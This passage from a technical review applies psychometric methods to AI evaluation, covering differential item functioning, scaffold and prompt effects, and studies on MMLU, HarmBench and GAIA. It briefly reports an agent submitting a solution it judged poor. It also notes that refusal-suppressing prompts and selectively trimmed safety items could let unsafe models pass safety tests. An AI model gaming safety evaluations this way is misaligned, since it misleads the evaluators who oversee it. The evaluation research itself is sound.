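Regularised methods select the anchors and estimate DIF together. They maximise the log-likelihood minus a penalty, λΣ|δⱼ|, where δⱼ is the DIF of item j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An item gets a non-zero δ only if this improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty, and the items left at zero act as anchors. In Wallin and Huang's example, the absolute DIF adds up to 1.4 in the true account and 2.6 in the false one, so the true account has the smaller penalty.

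It does so because most of the items are fair. With equal discriminations, the total is smallest when the median item's DIF is set to zero. If the third item also had a DIF of 0.6, the median would be 0.6, and the method would wrongly flag the two fair items as biased. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, point out that purification also relies on most items being fair, though analysts often don't state this assumption. They use the smallest-total condition to calculate confidence intervals and p-values for every item. Ordinary purification can't guarantee valid p-values because it uses the same data to choose the anchors and to test the items.

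Choosing a reference group is also hard when there are many groups. An evaluator comparing a dozen families of AI models, for example, has no obvious choice. Lyu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty*, avoid the choice by penalising the differences between all pairs of groups. Suppose a fair item's estimated difficulties in four groups are 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0. The differences from the first group total only 0.2, but the differences across all six pairs total 0.6, so the method pushes harder towards treating the item as fair. The penalty stops growing once a difference passes a set size, so the method doesn't shrink large, genuine DIF. In simulations, it identified DIF items more accurately than existing methods, even with several small groups.

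### Why a uniform shortfall looks like low ability

None of this helps if the handicap affects every item equally. The earlier table of three items showed one such case, and the general proof is short. Suppose a model with ability θ takes a test with a bad prompt that raises the difficulty of every item by c. Its chance of passing item j is

Pⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θ − (bⱼ + c)))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ((θ − c) − bⱼ))).

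The expression on the right is the chance of passing for a model with ability θ − c and a good prompt. It comes from moving c from the difficulty to the ability, which works for any item discrimination or difficulty. The probability of a whole set of independent answers is the product of the item probabilities, so it is also the same in both cases. **A DIF analysis of a single run therefore can't detect an elicitation shortfall that affects every item equally**, however many items the test has.

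Matching models by the number of items they pass hides a handicap that raises every item's difficulty by the same amount, c. Suppose two items have a = 1 and difficulties of −1 and 1. Among models that pass exactly one of them, the odds that it was the easier one are exp(θ + 1) / exp(θ − 1) = e², or a chance of about 88%. These odds don't depend on ability or on c, because both cancel out. A handicapped model with one pass is therefore as likely to have passed the easier item as any other model with one pass, so the comparison flags neither item.

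Psychometricians have encountered this limit in tests of people. In 1987, Fritz Drasgow looked for bias across whole ACT tests of English and mathematics and found none. Several readers of a draft suspected that the method forced the groups' curves to match even when they really differed. Humphry and Montuoro, in *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests*, argue that those readers may have been right.

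A bad prompt rarely makes every item harder by the same amount, but a DIF analysis detects only the differences between items. If a prompt raises the difficulties of three items by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, an analysis that sets the middle item's DIF to zero will report differences of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. It will wrongly attribute the remaining increase of 1.0 on every item to low ability.

### What further data would reveal it

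The simplest way to expose the handicap is to run the same model on the same items with a different prompt. If ability stays the same between runs, then

estimated θ in run 2 − estimated θ in run 1 ≈ c₁ − c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the handicaps from the two prompts. Testing organisations use this design when they move exams from paper to computer. Before the international TIMSS tests of mathematics and science went digital in 2019, Martin, Mullis and Foy had the same pupils take both versions. They balanced the order in which pupils took them, and their analysis covered 16,894 fourth-graders in 24 countries and 9,164 eighth-graders in 11. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* used people who had taken both forms of a language exam and found differences of at most about 0.17 in log odds, or roughly four percentage points on an item that half the candidates pass. AI models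 are easier subjects than pupils, because an evaluator can start the second run with no memory of the first.

When each person can take only one version of a test, analysts can assign the versions at random. *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* describes a German field test for the PISA school survey in which researchers randomly assigned 517 students to take the test on paper and 506 to take it on computer. The two groups should have the same ability on average, so the researchers could attribute a systematic gap in performance to the format.

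Analysts can also use items that the suspected handicap cannot affect. Humphry and Montuoro estimate each person's ability from the whole test, then check whether each group scores as expected on a subset of it. They also suggest testing people on additional items as a frame of reference for the original ones. If an evaluator suspects that a scaffold's file tools are faulty, tasks that need no files could provide that frame of reference. If a model has an estimated ability of 1.5 on those tasks and 0.5 on the rest, the tools may be lowering its score, or it may just be worse at work that involves files. Repairing the tools and running the tasks again would help distinguish these explanations.

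Testing a model with a second prompt shows only how much more one prompt lowers its score than the other. If both prompts lower the score by the same amount, the two scores match and the evaluator can't detect the shortfall. To compare two models, the evaluator also needs to run both of them with both prompts. If the new prompt raises model A's estimated ability by 0.2 and model B's by 1.2, the model-by-setting interaction is one unit of ability.

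## What happens when those methods are applied to AI models?

Psychometricians usually compare hundreds of people from each group, but AI evaluators may have only a few dozen models in total. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Only two developers had at least eight models in the data, so they compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic.

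With groups this small, a test can detect only very large DIF. On an item that half of each group passes, the log odds ratio has a standard error of about 0.74 (√(4/21 + 4/11)). The odds ratio must therefore exceed about 4.3 to be significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for testing hundreds of items, whereas ETS counts a ratio of 1.9 as large.

That calculation also assumes that the models are independent, but models from one developer share training data and methods. If the results of any two of the 21 models on an item had a correlation of 0.2 at equal ability, the group's average would be only about as precise as an average over four independent models (21 / (1 + 20 × 0.2) ≈ 4.2).

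Larger samples of models often contain near-copies. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed 1,000 entries for models with public weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The entries came from 869 distinct models, which represented only 50 combinations of family and size. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) deals with this by choosing 114 models, no two of which have answers that correlate at 0.8 or more.

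Another check is to drop one model at a time and estimate the item difficulties again. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports stable difficulties from just 12 models, and *GIM* (2026) runs a similar check on 47 model configurations. Stable difficulties show that no single model has a large effect on the estimates. The check is less informative about the effect of a group of related models, because dropping one model leaves its close relatives in the sample.

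Item response software also commonly assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, but a sample that mixes two generations of models may have two peaks. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* cites evidence that conventional estimates can be unreliable when models are few or their abilities are not normally distributed. It is also unclear what population the models should represent. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few pre-trained models.

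A big advantage of testing models rather than people is that an evaluator can repeat the test many times. With 50 runs of an item in each of two settings, the difference between a model's two pass rates has a standard error of at most 10 percentage points. Repeating the test on one model doesn't show how others would perform, so it can't show whether an item favours one developer's models in general. But an evaluator who only wants to compare model A with model B doesn't need to know that.

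### What can count as a group?

Researchers have grouped AI test takers in four main ways.

| Groups | Test takers | What DIF in an item could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model families | Different models in each group | One family's training covers the topic better, or the test setting suits it better |
| People and chatbots | People in one group, chatbots in the other | The two have different strengths, or the format suits one of them |
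| Languages | The same models in every group | Translation changed the item, or the models know less about the topic in that language |
| Prompt configurations | The same models in every group | The prompt makes this item unusually easy or hard |

The last two designs compare each model with itself. This can expose a handicap that affects every item equally, which a single run can't reveal.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats comparisons between prompt variants as a question of reliability and stability, and reserves invariance tests for comparisons between groups. That is reasonable if every model gets the same set of prompts, because an evaluator can then report how much the scores vary across them. But if model A gets one prompt and model B another, the groups being compared also differ in their prompts, which can bias the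 comparison.

### Thousands of prompts as groups

The most direct application to elicitation is PrismEval, a method from a 2026 University of Washington dissertation, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*. PrismEval treats each prompt configuration (a combination of choices such as the order and format of the answer options) as a group. The dissertation applies it to five open-weight models under 6,005 configurations.

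Conventional DIF methods can't cope with so many groups. A test with 100 items would need 600,500 separate difficulties. PrismEval uses a random item-effect model instead, which treats the changes in an item's difficulty as draws from a distribution. A simplified model of this kind is

log odds of passing = (θₘ + sₘₚ) − (bⱼ + uⱼₚ).

Here θₘ is the ability of model m, and sₘₚ is how much prompt p raises or lowers that ability. The analyst estimates sₘₚ by adding up the effects of the prompt's features. The usual difficulty of item j is bⱼ, and uⱼₚ is its extra difficulty under prompt p. The analyst assumes that uⱼₚ averages zero and estimates how widely it varies.

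The equation has two prompt terms because a prompt can change both the model's capability and the item's difficulty. A confusing layout might make a model misread the options throughout the test, while a new option order might affect only one question by putting a tempting wrong answer first. Comparing groups of people doesn't raise this problem in the same way, because assigning someone to a group for analysis doesn't change what that person can do.

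The data alone can't show how to divide a uniform change between the two terms, for the same reason that they can't distinguish a uniform shortfall from low ability. Assuming that uⱼₚ averages zero attributes the whole change to the model. An evaluator who thinks a bad prompt only hides an ability might prefer to attribute it to the test. Either way, the equation gives the same estimate of how much the prompt changes the model's score.

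The five models' scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were consistently more sensitive to it than others. Because of this model-by-setting interaction, the choice of prompt can affect how the models compare. A small set of tasks also shifted unusually in difficulty, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. Five models are too few to predict how sensitive a sixth will be, and reordering answer options is a much smaller change than giving a model new tools.

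### People and chatbots

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared students with six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It used a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam that over 4,800 people had taken. The researchers ran each chatbot 20 times and treated each of the 120 runs as an artificial student.

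On the chemistry test, the students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%, but their results on individual items differed widely. On item 17, 48% of students and 98% of chatbot runs were correct. On item 6, the figures were 92% and 48%. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 exam items. Logistic regression with a minimum effect size flagged ten items on each test.

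Mantel–Haenszel flagged all 20 items that logistic regression flagged, but in the opposite direction every time. For example, it lists item 6 as favouring the chatbots, even though they did far worse on it. A pattern this regular looks more like a reversed label in the Mantel–Haenszel results than a statistical artefact, which is what Zeinfeld and colleagues suggest checking for. The raw pass rates on the chemistry test support the directions from logistic regression.

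To measure false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. Logistic regression raised no false alarms on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged three items that barely correlated with the rest of the test. The researchers therefore recommend using logistic regression on items that correlate at least 0.2 with the rest of the test.

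The random students in this check were different people, whereas the 120 chatbot runs came from only six systems. Twenty runs of one chatbot are like one student taking the test twenty times, so the real analysis could produce more false alarms than the check suggests. The chatbots' scores also had two peaks, one for each generation, and the newer models might have seen some of the questions in training.

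Two chemistry experts examined the items that logistic regression had flagged. They found that chatbots did relatively well on items with clear rules, such as assigning oxidation states, and relatively badly on items that required reading diagrams, interpreting subtle wording or calculating in several steps. But the researchers had attached the whole test as a PDF and asked for a list of final answers. Chatbots might do better on the items they did badly on if they got one question at a time and room to show their working, so the results don't establish which weaknesses would remain with better elicitation.

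### The same test in different languages

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 models on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven. They did not begin with classical DIF because it requires matching groups on ability, and the language itself affects how well a model performs. If a model solves fewer problems in Swahili, the translated problems may be harder or the model may be less able in Swahili.

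They avoided the matching problem by estimating item parameters separately in each language and comparing how the items ranked. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between languages was 0.54 when the mathematics problems were ranked by difficulty and only about 0.19 when they were ranked by discrimination. Noise explains only part of this disagreement. Within one language, discriminations estimated from two halves of the models had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with about 0.10 between languages.

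Dhar and colleagues later run a DIF analysis, using anchor items to avoid assuming that the models are equally able in every language. The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. Of the other mathematics items, an average of 48% showed DIF relative to English, with a range of 34% to 63% across languages. On MMLU the average was 32%, but the figure for Swahili was 69%. Across both tests, the average shift in difficulty was enough to change a model's chance of passing an item by about 22 percentage points.

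These shifts are relative to the anchors, so they exclude any translation effect that all the items share. The same responses produced both the anchors and the results, and Wallin and Huang warn that significance tests need to account for this.

The choice of statistic also affects which subjects look stable. Dhar and colleagues found more agreement about difficulty ranks in science and medicine than in other subjects. Yet science and mathematics questions had the highest rate of DIF on MMLU, at 45%, compared with 24% in the humanities. Both results can be true if the science questions differ so much in difficulty that large shifts seldom change their order, so consistent rankings don't show that the items are invariant.

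### Can evaluators assume invariance between model families?

Sühr and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot assume invariance between language models. MMLU has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. Further training on legal questions would raise a model's average score, but they think it would be absurd to conclude that the model had become more generally intelligent. Developers train their models on different data and to different degrees, so two models with the same score need not have the same general ability.

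In this example, the legal training violates invariance. Having almost six times as many law questions as chemistry questions also gives law more weight, but that doesn't violate invariance by itself because the weights are the same for every model. Suppose the training raises a model's log odds on every law question by 1, and the model used to pass half of them. It now passes 73%, which raises its MMLU average by about 2.9 points. Other models with the same general ability don't get those points. The example shows how invariance can fail, but not how often it does or how much it matters.

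Paquin and Jain provide some evidence on how often MMLU items are harder for one model family than for another of similar ability. They sorted models into ten ability levels and used the Mantel–Haenszel procedure to compare three families with 319 Llama models. The share of items with moderate or large differences (ETS category B or C) was 43% for Mixtral, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. Many of the models are variants of one another, which makes the differences look more statistically certain than they are. Even so, these rates are far too high to justify assuming invariance.

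Item difficulties also change between generations of models. Paquin and Jain estimated them separately from 99 older and 606 newer models, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83. Measurement noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.97. An evaluator who tracks progress with difficulties estimated from old models may therefore be using a slightly outdated scale.

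Widespread DIF distorts rankings much less. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* tests this on five benchmarks with five model families. To limit the effect of related models, it divides the models' owners into two halves, uses one half to find items with little DIF, and scores the other half's models on those items. Only 2.5–4.2% of comparisons between models from different families reversed, but 31–47% reversed among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other.

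Some of those reversals happened because the new test was shorter. On four of the benchmarks, random subsets of the same length and similar composition reversed 11–25% of the close pairs, and choosing items with little DIF raised that share by 17–29 percentage points. On the fifth, choosing items this way made no difference. No model family had a consistent advantage across benchmarks.

Sühr and colleagues are therefore right that evaluators should test invariance instead of assuming it. They also accept that leaderboards are useful for ranking models, and the small number of reversals supports this for models whose scores are far apart.

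### When one score mixes several traits

Fair geometry questions can show DIF on a test that is mostly algebra, and the same can happen when a safety test mixes several kinds of refusal. This may explain most of the DIF that Stewart and colleagues found in HarmBench. They used 398 items of three types: direct harmful requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure flagged 13 items when they matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal, but only one when they matched them separately within each type. A statistical model with three traits also predicted held-out responses better than one with a single trait. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the copyright items differ because they depend mostly on what an AI model memorised in training.

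The drop from 13 items to one doesn't prove that the developers' models behave alike. The analysis estimates each type of refusal from the same items it tests, so the estimate can absorb a real difference between developers. The groups are also small. Stewart and colleagues found no DIF between closed and open-weight models, although their average scores were 0.78 and 0.51. The absence of DIF doesn't rule out a handicap shared by every item.

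The mixture is weaker in MMLU. Paquin and Jain estimate a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in the other subjects. They warn that 22% of the top 50 models on the whole test drop out of the top 50 on science and mathematics. But about 14% also drop out on a random set of questions of the same size, so most of the change comes from using fewer questions.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, looks for separate traits across 16 benchmarks, using results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions. Ai2 fitted a statistical model in which each question can depend on several abilities at once. The analysis found two main dimensions without using any information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Ai2 interprets these dimensions as general reasoning and safety.

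Most benchmarks matched their labels, but two safety benchmarks did not. One of them, BBQ, tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety, perhaps because its questions require keeping track of who did what. A prompt that gets a model to reason more carefully could therefore raise its BBQ score without changing its biases.

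The other exception, WMDP, tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. In Ai2's scoring, a higher score means the model provided *less* dangerous knowledge. The scores correlated at −0.89 with reasoning and did not correlate significantly with safety. The scoring gives the same credit for refusing as for not knowing the answer. A prompt that prevents refusals could therefore lower the scores of models that know the answers but usually refuse, while barely affecting models that don't know them.

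Ai2 notes that the dimensions depend on which benchmarks go into the analysis, and that the models it analyzed all date from March 2025 or earlier. Finding two dimensions shows which abilities a score reflects, but it doesn't test invariance, which is whether equally able models from different groups have the same chance of passing each item.

No published study seems to have run a formal invariance test on a dangerous-capability evaluation. The closest is the HarmBench audit, which includes 67 items on cybercrime and 56 on chemical or biological harm. However, a model passes these items by refusing, so the score reflects its tendency to comply rather than its skill.

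DIF tests need results for each item, but evaluators often publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing item-level results. For dangerous tasks, evaluators could keep the tasks secret and release a table of which models passed which numbered items. Ai2 warns, however, that someone could use item-level estimates to remove the most informative safety questions and build a test that an unsafe model would pass.

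Another obstacle is that safety tests often have strong ceiling effects, as *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) observes. An item that every model passes can't show whether it favours one group. Three of the four refusal tests that Stewart and colleagues considered had average pass rates of 92–94%, so they could analyse only the fourth, HarmBench, this way.

Evaluators with too few models for a DIF test can still use person-fit statistics, which *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies to safety benchmarks. These check whether one model's pattern of passes and failures is plausible for its estimated ability. They would flag a model that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones, which could happen if a faulty tool affects the easy tasks. The check still requires item difficulties estimated from other models.

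### Adding the elicitation setting to a statistical model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a more general tool, the generalized linear mixed model. In its report AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use it to analyse 22 models on three benchmarks. A simple version for pass-or-fail items is

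log odds of passing = θₘ − bⱼ,

where θₘ is a separate constant for each model and the difficulties bⱼ are draws from a distribution. This is the two-parameter item response model with every discrimination set to 1.

Keller and colleagues distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. If a model always passes 120 of 200 questions and always fails the other 80, its accuracy on this test is exactly 60%. But if the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, its accuracy on the pool is uncertain, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. In their analyses, mixed models estimated this second kind of accuracy more precisely than simple averages did, but they required extra assumptions.

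The statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two sets of tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments were valid, on which the tested AI models averaged about 83%. The AI models were more consistent on each table question than on each argument question, but their results varied more from one table question to another.

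To study elicitation, an evaluator can add terms for the setting k:

log odds of passing = θₘ + sₖ + iₘₖ − (bⱼ + uⱼₖ).

The average effect of the setting is sₖ, and uⱼₖ is any extra difficulty it gives item j. The model-by-setting term, iₘₖ, is how much more or less the setting helps model m than it helps the average model. In the first section's example, the planning scaffold raised model A from 62% to 66% and model B from 55% to 74%. If all the items were equally difficult, those gains would be 0.17 and 0.85 in log odds. The average effect would be 0.51, and the model-by-setting term would be −0.34 for A and +0.34 for B.

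Researchers already use parts of this equation. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes terms for test conditions, such as whether the model can search the web, and a separate baseline for each prompt. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) estimates, for each item, the effects of the model, the language and their combination. It doesn't treat the results as conventional DIF because the analysis doesn't adjust for a latent trait. *HiBayES* (2025) provides software for fitting related models.

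The size of the interaction between model and prompt depends on the scale used to measure performance. If a new prompt raises one model from 90% to 95% and another from 50% to 68%, the second gains 13 points more than the first. In log odds, both gain about 0.75 and the interaction disappears. An evaluator who cares about the number of tasks a model completes should convert log-odds results back to percentages before judging whether the difference matters.

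Estimating the interaction for A and B still requires running both in both scaffolds, because no statistical model can replace missing runs. Running only a third model, C, in both scaffolds would show how much the planning scaffold helps C, which might be more or less than it helps A or B.

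## How much do prompts and scaffolds change capability comparisons?

In 2026 a few researchers measured the model-by-setting interaction or came close. Some found that the scaffold matters a great deal, others that it hardly matters, and one that scores shift across scaffolds while rankings stay stable. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies held different things fixed.

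### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Three models came from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, from weakest to strongest), one from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.5). Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and used 139 questions, 53 from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next.

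Every model ran in three scaffolds. ReAct, the baseline, is a simple loop of reasoning and acting. In planner–actor–rater, one model plays three roles: the planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. With three attempts at each question, the design included 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished.

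The table shows accuracy on the 86 harder questions, excluding runs that ended early because of a fault in Anthropic's API. The figures in brackets include those runs as failures.

| | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% (42.6%) | 24.5% (22.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% (62.0%) | 71.0% (59.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% (69.8%) | 82.4% (65.5%) |
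| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus scored 28 points higher with the planner–actor–rater scaffold than with ReAct, and a different model leads in each scaffold. The leading models' confidence intervals overlap in every scaffold, so the data don't establish which model is best in any of them.

The evidence that a scaffold's effect differs between AI models is stronger. Starace's likelihood-ratio test strongly favoured a statistical model that allows for such differences. Even with the faulty runs counted as failures, the chi-square statistic was 83 on eight degrees of freedom, well above the 15.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. The analysis treats the three attempts at a question as more independent than they are, but the result is still significant at the 0.1% level after a crude correction that divides the statistic by three.

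Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Perhaps Opus had little room to improve on the easier questions, or perhaps a poor scaffold wastes more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard. Starace's data fit both explanations.

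Planner–actor–rater mainly helped Anthropic's models. Compared with ReAct, it added 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, but only 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5. The gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 are not distinguishable from zero. Gemini did benefit from another structured scaffold, planner-then-executor, which added 17 points. Haiku scored 7 points lower with it than with ReAct, though that drop could be chance.

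The 28-point figure for Opus warrants more caution than the interaction does. ReAct kept its standard tools, which include a web browser but no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them avoids this problem. Switching from planner–actor–rater to planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's score by 26 points and raised Gemini's by 11, while the other three models' scores changed by less than five. The same switch moved Gemini from about three points behind GPT-5.5 to about four points ahead. Neither model had any failed runs, so this reversal doesn't depend on how one counts errors, but a four-point lead on 86 questions could easily be chance.

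The interface fault affected 314 runs, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Opus's gap is 28 points if these runs are left out and 14 if they are counted as failures. Leaving them out assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. This may be too generous, because the fault occurred when a model fetched web pages, and questions that need more browsing may be harder. If Opus had passed every attempt it didn't finish, the gap would have been 32 points, so the true figure is between 14 and 32.

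Starace also turned reasoning off for every model, contrary to the registered plan, because the cost of reasoning was unpredictable. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace reasoning that the model would otherwise do, so the gaps might be smaller with reasoning on.

The models scored lower in ReAct even though they made more tool calls there on the harder questions, averaging 22 per attempt, compared with 9 in planner–actor–rater and 6 in planner-then-executor. When a tool call failed, they reached the right answer in 38% of ReAct attempts, compared with 57% in planner–actor–rater and 51% in planner-then-executor.

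Elicitation gaps of this size have appeared elsewhere. Starace cites a 2025 paper by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. That result covers only one model, so it can't show whether elicitation changes how models rank. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. All three scored lowest with ReAct, and one model's score varied by 27 points across scaffolds. But each model had only 15 tasks and one attempt at each, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two of them.

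### METR's scaffolds against the developers' own

ReAct did much better in a comparison that METR published in February 2026. Sceptics had wondered why METR measures time horizons in general-purpose scaffolds when Anthropic and OpenAI have built coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, optimised for their own models. METR therefore compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, the plan-and-vote scaffold METR first developed for o1-preview.

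Neither difference was statistically significant. METR drew many random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons in each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which is some evidence that Triframe does better. This kind of test can miss a moderate difference, and METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold "doesn't make a huge difference" for these two models. Its less thorough tests of earlier models had suggested the same.

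Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off at its budget of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed. METR also read transcripts of tasks on which the developers' agents had done badly, and corrected some scores where the grading software had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks.

Some of the remaining failures suggest a poor fit between the agents and the test. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, as if to a user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, assessed its solution as not very good, and submitted it anyway.

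METR notes in a footnote that, in preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 seemed to do better with Triframe. METR gives no figures, but if the pattern is real, running both models in ReAct would favour Opus 4.5, and running both in Triframe would favour GPT-5. METR's main comparison couldn't show this because it tested each model only in the general scaffold that seemed to suit it and in its developer's own scaffold. A specialised agent may perform little better than a general scaffold that already suits a model, even if an unsuitable scaffold would greatly reduce the model's performance.

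### Ranking agents and ranking models

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that rankings stay stable across 33 scaffolds even though scores shift. Because running a full agent benchmark is expensive, Ndzomga asked whether results on a subset of the tasks could predict results on all of them, using data from eight benchmarks and more than 70 model configurations. In the test most relevant to scaffolds, Ndzomga excluded every agent built on one scaffold, used the remaining agents to choose the tasks and fit the prediction, and then predicted the excluded agents' results.

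The predicted and actual ranks had a correlation of 0.92, and the predictions put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The predicted scores were less accurate, explaining 65% of the variation in actual scores, compared with 90% when Ndzomga set aside one agent at a time. These figures use the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark. Across all the methods, the rank correlation averaged 0.87, and the predicted scores explained an average of 50% of the variation. Some of the agreement arises because the tasks in the subset also count towards the full score.

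An "agent" here is a fixed pair of a model and a scaffold, so the invented models A and B from the first section make four agents in two scaffolds. A well-chosen half of the test might rank those four correctly every time, even though A beats B in the simple loop and loses to it in the planning scaffold. Ndzomga's result shows that part of a test can rank agents nearly as well as the whole test. It doesn't show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes, which Starace tested. Seven of the eight benchmarks also had only two scaffolds.

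Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined both kinds of ranking in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, using much of the same data. They define reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. On nine benchmarks, it was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. The contrast is greatest on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, where Ndzomga's subsets ranked agents with an average correlation of 0.92 but Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of the model ranking at only 0.15.

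Adding tasks doesn't fix this. If a test had unlimited tasks and used n scaffolds, the reliability of its model ranking would be

V / (V + I / n),

where V is the variance of the models' abilities averaged over scaffolds, and I is the variance of the model-by-scaffold interaction. If V and I are equal, the reliability is 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. On Online Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. On none of the nine benchmarks would the gain exceed about 0.10.

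They also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank models on the same tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers, where 1 is perfect agreement. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the one for Online Mind2Web could be anywhere between 0.00 and 0.58. The choice of scaffold also strongly affected which tasks the agents solved, even when no scaffold was better overall. Equal total scores in two scaffolds therefore don't show that the tasks work the same way in both.

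Adding benchmarks improves a general ranking of models on agent tasks more than adding tasks to a single benchmark does. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, because advantages that a model has on only one benchmark partly average out.

### Prompt wording

The first results showing large prompt effects came from models that are now old. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) summarises two of them. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that subtle changes to a prompt's format could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 points, and that formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. Mizrahi and colleagues found that model rankings under different prompts agreed only weakly or moderately.

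Maia Polo and colleagues found a smaller effect when they ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first every time. Within a single subject, most models' accuracy varied by about 10 points between the best and worst templates, but much of this averaged out over the 57 subjects. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged answers from four models of similar ability, using 100 versions of the grading prompt. The models' ranking changed with 36% of the versions.

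In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They reworded the test material itself, either by substituting synonyms or changing the grammar, for example from active to passive. The table gives the average drop in score and Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that kept their order minus the share that swapped.

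| Benchmark | Loss from synonyms | τ | Loss from grammar | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
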